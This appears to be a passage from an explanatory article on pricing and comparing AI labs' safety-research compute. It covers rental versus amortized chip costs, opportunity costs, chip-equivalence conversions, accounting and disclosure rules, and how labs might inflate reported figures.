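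Labs that rent don't all pay the same rate either. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and Anthropic $6.8 billion, or 42 percent as much. But Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's fleet was 68 percent the size of OpenAI's at the end of the year. If that ratio held all year, Anthropic paid about 61 percent as much as OpenAI per H100-equivalent-hour. With OpenAI paying $2.35 an hour, Anthropic's 100 million hours would cost $143 million.

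The true difference in price may be smaller. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and that the two companies' spending figures may not cover the same things. The estimate of Anthropic's fleet relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors about its competitor. But Anthropic uses many TPUs and Amazon chips, which are probably cheaper than Nvidia's, so some difference is likely.

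### Which figure to use for a Google chip

The $2,203 figure is the right starting point for Google's amortized cost because it estimates what Google paid. The $12,119 figure is closer to what another buyer would have had to pay for the same computing power, so it suits a comparison that applies the same prices to every lab. Using the higher figure would bring Google's cost back up to $120 million, the same as Meta's.

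Neither figure is very precise. Cottier and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally more uncertain for models trained on TPUs. Excluding those models raises their estimate of growth in the cost of training leading models from a factor of 2.4 a year to about 2.9.

A production cost may also leave out the cost of designing the chip. If a design cost $500 million and Google made 500,000 of the chips, design would add $1,000 to the $2,203 cost of making each one. But once Google has finished the design, using one more chip for safety research doesn't add to the design cost.

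### What each lab gives up

Google could have rented the chips to cloud customers, so its opportunity cost is the rent it gave up, which an analyst can estimate without either of the TPU figures. If customers would have paid $2.35 per H100-equivalent-hour, the 100 million hours cost Google up to $235 million in lost rent, more than three times the $73 million on its books.

Google may reasonably value an hour of compute at more or less than this lost rent. As Hindustan Times points out, Google invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power, resells Claude and competes with it. Renting Anthropic an extra hour could therefore earn Google rent and raise the value of its stake, but also help a competitor of its Gemini models.

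Google also rents chips from SpaceX, at about $4.60 per H100-equivalent-hour using the earlier conversion. If Google's safety work makes it rent an extra 100 million hours from SpaceX, that compute costs it $460 million. The same work could therefore be priced at $73 million, $235 million or $460 million, depending on whether an analyst uses what Google paid for its chips, what it could charge for them or what it would pay to replace them.

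SpaceX's alternative use for its chips is easier to see. In the filing passage that Willison quotes, SpaceX describes using its compute for its own AI, such as training Grok 5 at Colossus II, while letting out some capacity at both Colossus sites. If SpaceX did safety research on chips it could have let at Google's rate, it would give up about $460 million, minus any costs it saved by not having a customer.

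SpaceX must give its customers 90 days' notice to take chips back, so a safety team that needs compute next week can only use chips SpaceX has kept or hasn't yet rented out. SpaceX would probably otherwise use the chips it has kept to train Grok, and that use has no market price.

Published rental prices don't show what Meta gives up when it uses its chips for safety work. Those chips could instead improve its AI models or the systems that recommend ads, and only Meta can estimate how much revenue that would bring. Suppose it's $3 an hour. For a lab that rents its compute from others, earns an 80 percent margin and has customers waiting, serving those customers instead would be worth $11.75 an hour.

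### How the ranking reverses

So far the labs have done identical work. Now suppose Google does three times as much safety research as the renting lab, Meta twice as much and SpaceX 20 percent more. The hours in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that Google would otherwise rent out its TPUs at $2.35.

| Lab | Safety hours | At a common $2.35 | At the lab's own cost | At the value of its alternative |
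|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 300 million | $705 million (1st) | $219 million (3rd) | $705 million (2nd) |
| Meta | 200 million | $470 million (2nd) | $240 million (1st) | $600 million (3rd) |
| SpaceX | 120 million | $282 million (3rd) | $144 million (4th) | $552 million (4th) |
| Renting lab | 100 million | $235 million (4th) | $235 million (2nd) | $1,175 million (1st) |

Google does the most research but ranks third by what each lab paid. The renting lab ranks first by what each lab gave up, even though it does the least research. If Google's alternative were renting fewer chips from SpaceX, its 300 million hours would be worth $1.38 billion, and it would rank first in the last column too.

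In general, suppose one lab uses *h* safety hours that an analyst prices at *p* each, and another uses *k* hours priced at *q*. The first lab appears to do more if

*h* / *k* > *q* / *p*

If each lab's safety compute is priced at that lab's own cost, Google appears to spend more than the renting lab only if it does more than 3.2 times as much safety research (2.35 / 0.73).

### Common prices and exchange rates

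Economists have a similar problem when they compare countries. Suppose a haircut costs $5 in Delhi and $30 in New York at the market exchange rate. If statisticians convert each country's output into dollars at that rate, an Indian haircut counts for a sixth of an American one, even if the two are equally good. To compare how much each country produces, they can use purchasing power parity, which values haircuts in both countries at the same price.

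Valuing each lab's compute at its own cost is like comparing countries' output at market exchange rates. An hour on Google's cheap TPUs counts for less than an equivalent hour that Anthropic rents, just as a haircut in Delhi counts for less than the same haircut in a richer city. A common price removes this difference. If there is only one price per H100-equivalent-hour, labs rank the same by value as by hours, so the price is useful mainly for combining compute and salaries into one total.

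The shadow price measures what the buyer gave up. If the customer in Delhi earns $10 a day and the one in New York earns $240, the $5 haircut costs half a day's wages and the $30 haircut an eighth. These fractions measure what the customers gave up, but not how many haircuts the barbers gave. Comparing labs this way also requires each lab's own estimate of what else its chips could have done, which depends on the lab's goals.

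Giving each type of chip its own common price also means that a change in rents can reverse two labs' ranking even if their use of compute stays the same. Suppose lab X uses 100 million H100-hours for safety and lab Y uses 60 million H200-hours. When both chips rent for $2 an hour, X's compute is worth $200 million and Y's $120 million. If the rents then rise to $2.70 and $5.20, in line with the increases Asianet Newsable reported for 2026, X's compute is worth $270 million and Y's $312 million.

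Statisticians who compare countries often calculate the ratio at two sets of prices and take the geometric mean, which is how a Fisher index works. X does 1.67 times as much as Y at the old rents and 0.87 times as much at the new ones. The square root of 1.67 × 0.87 is about 1.2, so X comes out about 20 percent ahead. This average is a reasonable compromise, but a reader should still see both ratios, because the average hides that Y is ahead at the new rents.

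Copper costs about the same in most countries because traders can ship it. If labs could rent chips to each other as freely, the market rent would equal every lab's shadow price, and a common price would measure both how much research a lab does and what it gives up to do it. The deal between Google and SpaceX is a small step in that direction, but shortages and security worries limited this kind of trade in 2026.

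### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

These comparisons all assume that an H100-equivalent-hour is the same amount of computing at every lab. The usual conversion uses the speed of 8-bit operations, which are less precise than 16-bit operations but often faster. Google rates the TPU v4 at 275 trillion operations a second at both 8 and 16 bits. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion a second at 8 bits but about 989 trillion at 16.

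About 7.2 TPU v4s match one H100 on the usual 8-bit measure, so 100 million H100-equivalent hours would be 720 million TPU-hours. But if the safety team's experiments need 16-bit numbers, only 3.6 TPUs match an H100, and the same TPU-hours would do as much work as 200 million H100-hours.

The choice also affects how cheap Google's chips look. At $2,203 each, 7.2 TPU v4s cost about $15,900 to make, not much less than the roughly $20,000 an H100 chip costs in the example. The 3.6 that match it at 16 bits cost about $7,900. The $73 million in the first table therefore holds only if Google saves as much on its current chips, compared with an H100, as it did on the TPU v4, compared with an equivalent GPU.

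Differences in memory and networking distort the comparison further, as they did for OpenAI's older chips. Counts of H100-equivalents also leave out the weeks a research team may spend getting code that runs well on Nvidia's chips to run well on TPUs.

### What the labs' accounts contain

Anthropic's accounts are the most useful because the company does little besides AI. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17. A day later it priced its shares at $83, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

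The accounts separate the cost of serving customers from research and development, which lets readers estimate Anthropic's margin. They are much less useful for counting safety hours. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic names the kinds of chips it uses but doesn't say what percentage of its compute, or how many gigawatts, each kind provides.

The first amendment added results for the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. According to Rijo, Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to short-term compute and a donation-matching program. So even an analyst who knew Anthropic's own costs would have to decide whether the safety team used cheap long-term compute, expensive short-term compute or a mixture.

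The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified his reporting. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, says the accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Outsiders can use a lab's bill from one supplier to help estimate its total compute, but not how much of that compute went to safety.

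Labs inside larger companies are even harder to compare. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 puts the development of its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", a category that also includes philanthropy and some fines. Epoch AI has to estimate how much compute Google and Meta allocate to their AI labs. It excludes chips that the parent company rents to others and tries to exclude compute used for ordinary business, such as recommending ads, though it admits that the distinction isn't clear-cut.

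### What the rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is the closest thing to a rule about safety compute. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to giving the people who manage severe risks appropriate resources, including compute, and to giving evaluation teams enough compute for long and repeated tests. But it sets no minimum number of hours or share of total compute, and no method for pricing it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

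Accounting rules don't require labs to report what they spend on safety. In the United States, companies generally have to record research and development as an expense when they do the work, and disclose the total. If a company buys chips that it can reuse in other projects, it records them as assets and charges depreciation. The research costs of a lab that owns its chips therefore include depreciation, while those of a lab that rents include rent, even though both follow the same rule.

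Under international standards, by contrast, once a project meets certain tests, including technical feasibility, the company has to record further development costs as an asset and spread them over later years. Most alignment research would probably be an immediate expense under both systems, but the cost of building a safeguard for a nearly finished product might count as an asset under international standards.

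Safety costs also fall under more than one heading. A lab would normally count an alignment experiment as research, but running a classifier on customers' requests as part of the cost of serving them. An estimate based only on research spending would therefore omit the cost of the classifier.

The rules for donated compute are clearer, at least for the recipient. An American nonprofit that gets free chip time generally has to record it at fair value, which is roughly the market price, and explain how it arrived at the figure. If a lab gives an outside safety group 1 million H100-hours, the group might record $2.35 million, even if the hours cost the lab only $1.2 million.

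Credits for using a lab's models can make the difference larger. At an 80 percent margin, $1 million of credits costs the lab about $200,000 to serve, or about $100,000 if half of them expire unused. A lab that announces a $1 million gift is quoting its list price. If the lab and the outside group both include the gift in their safety budgets, anyone adding up safety spending across the field will count it twice.

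### What a lab would have to publish

A useful disclosure could be quite short. This example is for an imaginary lab with two kinds of chips.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Period | July to September 2026 |
| Safety hours | 50 million on H100s, 20 million on GB200s |
| Purpose | 45% alignment research, 15% evaluations, 40% safeguards and monitoring |
| All hours | 2 billion on H100s, 800 million on GB200s |
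| Price used | $2.35 per H100-equivalent-hour, the one-year contract rate from March 2026 |
| What the total covers | All training, research and serving, including serving through other companies' clouds; no chips let to outsiders |

Epoch AI counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so this lab used about 100.6 million H100-equivalent hours for safety, which is 2.5 percent of the compute. Those hours are worth $236 million at the stated price, or $121 million for a reader who prefers the $1.20 amortized cost. A reader who thinks the conversion undervalues GB200s can use the separate hours for each chip instead.

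The last row matters because labs define their totals differently. When another company's cloud sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the compute and records all of the revenue. Epoch AI explains that before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the compute in similar sales and recorded only its 20 percent share of the revenue. If serving through other clouds made up a fifth of the imaginary lab's total, leaving it out would raise the safety share from 2.5 to 3.1 percent.

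### How a lab could inflate each measure

A lab can't inflate a count of GPU-hours by choosing a high price, but it can in other ways. It could reserve 1,000 chips for its safety team and leave 700 of them idle, since idle hours still count. It could give the team its oldest chips, or relabel work it would do anyway, such as training a model to make fewer coding mistakes. Listing hours by chip type would reveal the use of old chips, and reporting the share of hours each type was in use would show how many were idle.

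Even if all labs' compute is valued at common prices, a lab can still argue for the prices that make it look best. A lab with many H200s would prefer the rents of October 2026 to those of January. Someone outside the labs should therefore choose the prices, preferably before seeing any lab's compute hours.

A lab has more control over the figure it reports if it uses its own costs. Suppose it pays $2 an hour under long contracts and $4 for short-term compute. It could report 100 million hours of safety compute as $200 million or $400 million, depending on which contracts it assigned them to. A company with an in-house AI lab can also set the price it charges that lab. If SpaceX charged its AI division $4.60 an hour for compute that cost $1.20, the division could report the same 100 million hours as $460 million instead of $120 million, and the extra $340 million would stay within the company.

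Displaced revenue is probably the easiest measure to inflate, because the lab can assume that a customer was waiting for every hour. If 70 percent of the safety hours ran at night on chips nobody else wanted, the 100 million hours displaced about $353 million of revenue, not $1,175 million. An auditor could check the lab's assumption against records of when the jobs ran and whether the lab was turning customers away at the time.

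Relabelling would be the hardest manipulation to detect, since it doesn't change the logs. The best protection is to require labs to recalculate their figures for earlier periods whenever they change what counts as safety. If a lab's safety hours double in the quarter when it starts including ordinary product testing, the recalculated figures would show how much of the increase came from the new definition.
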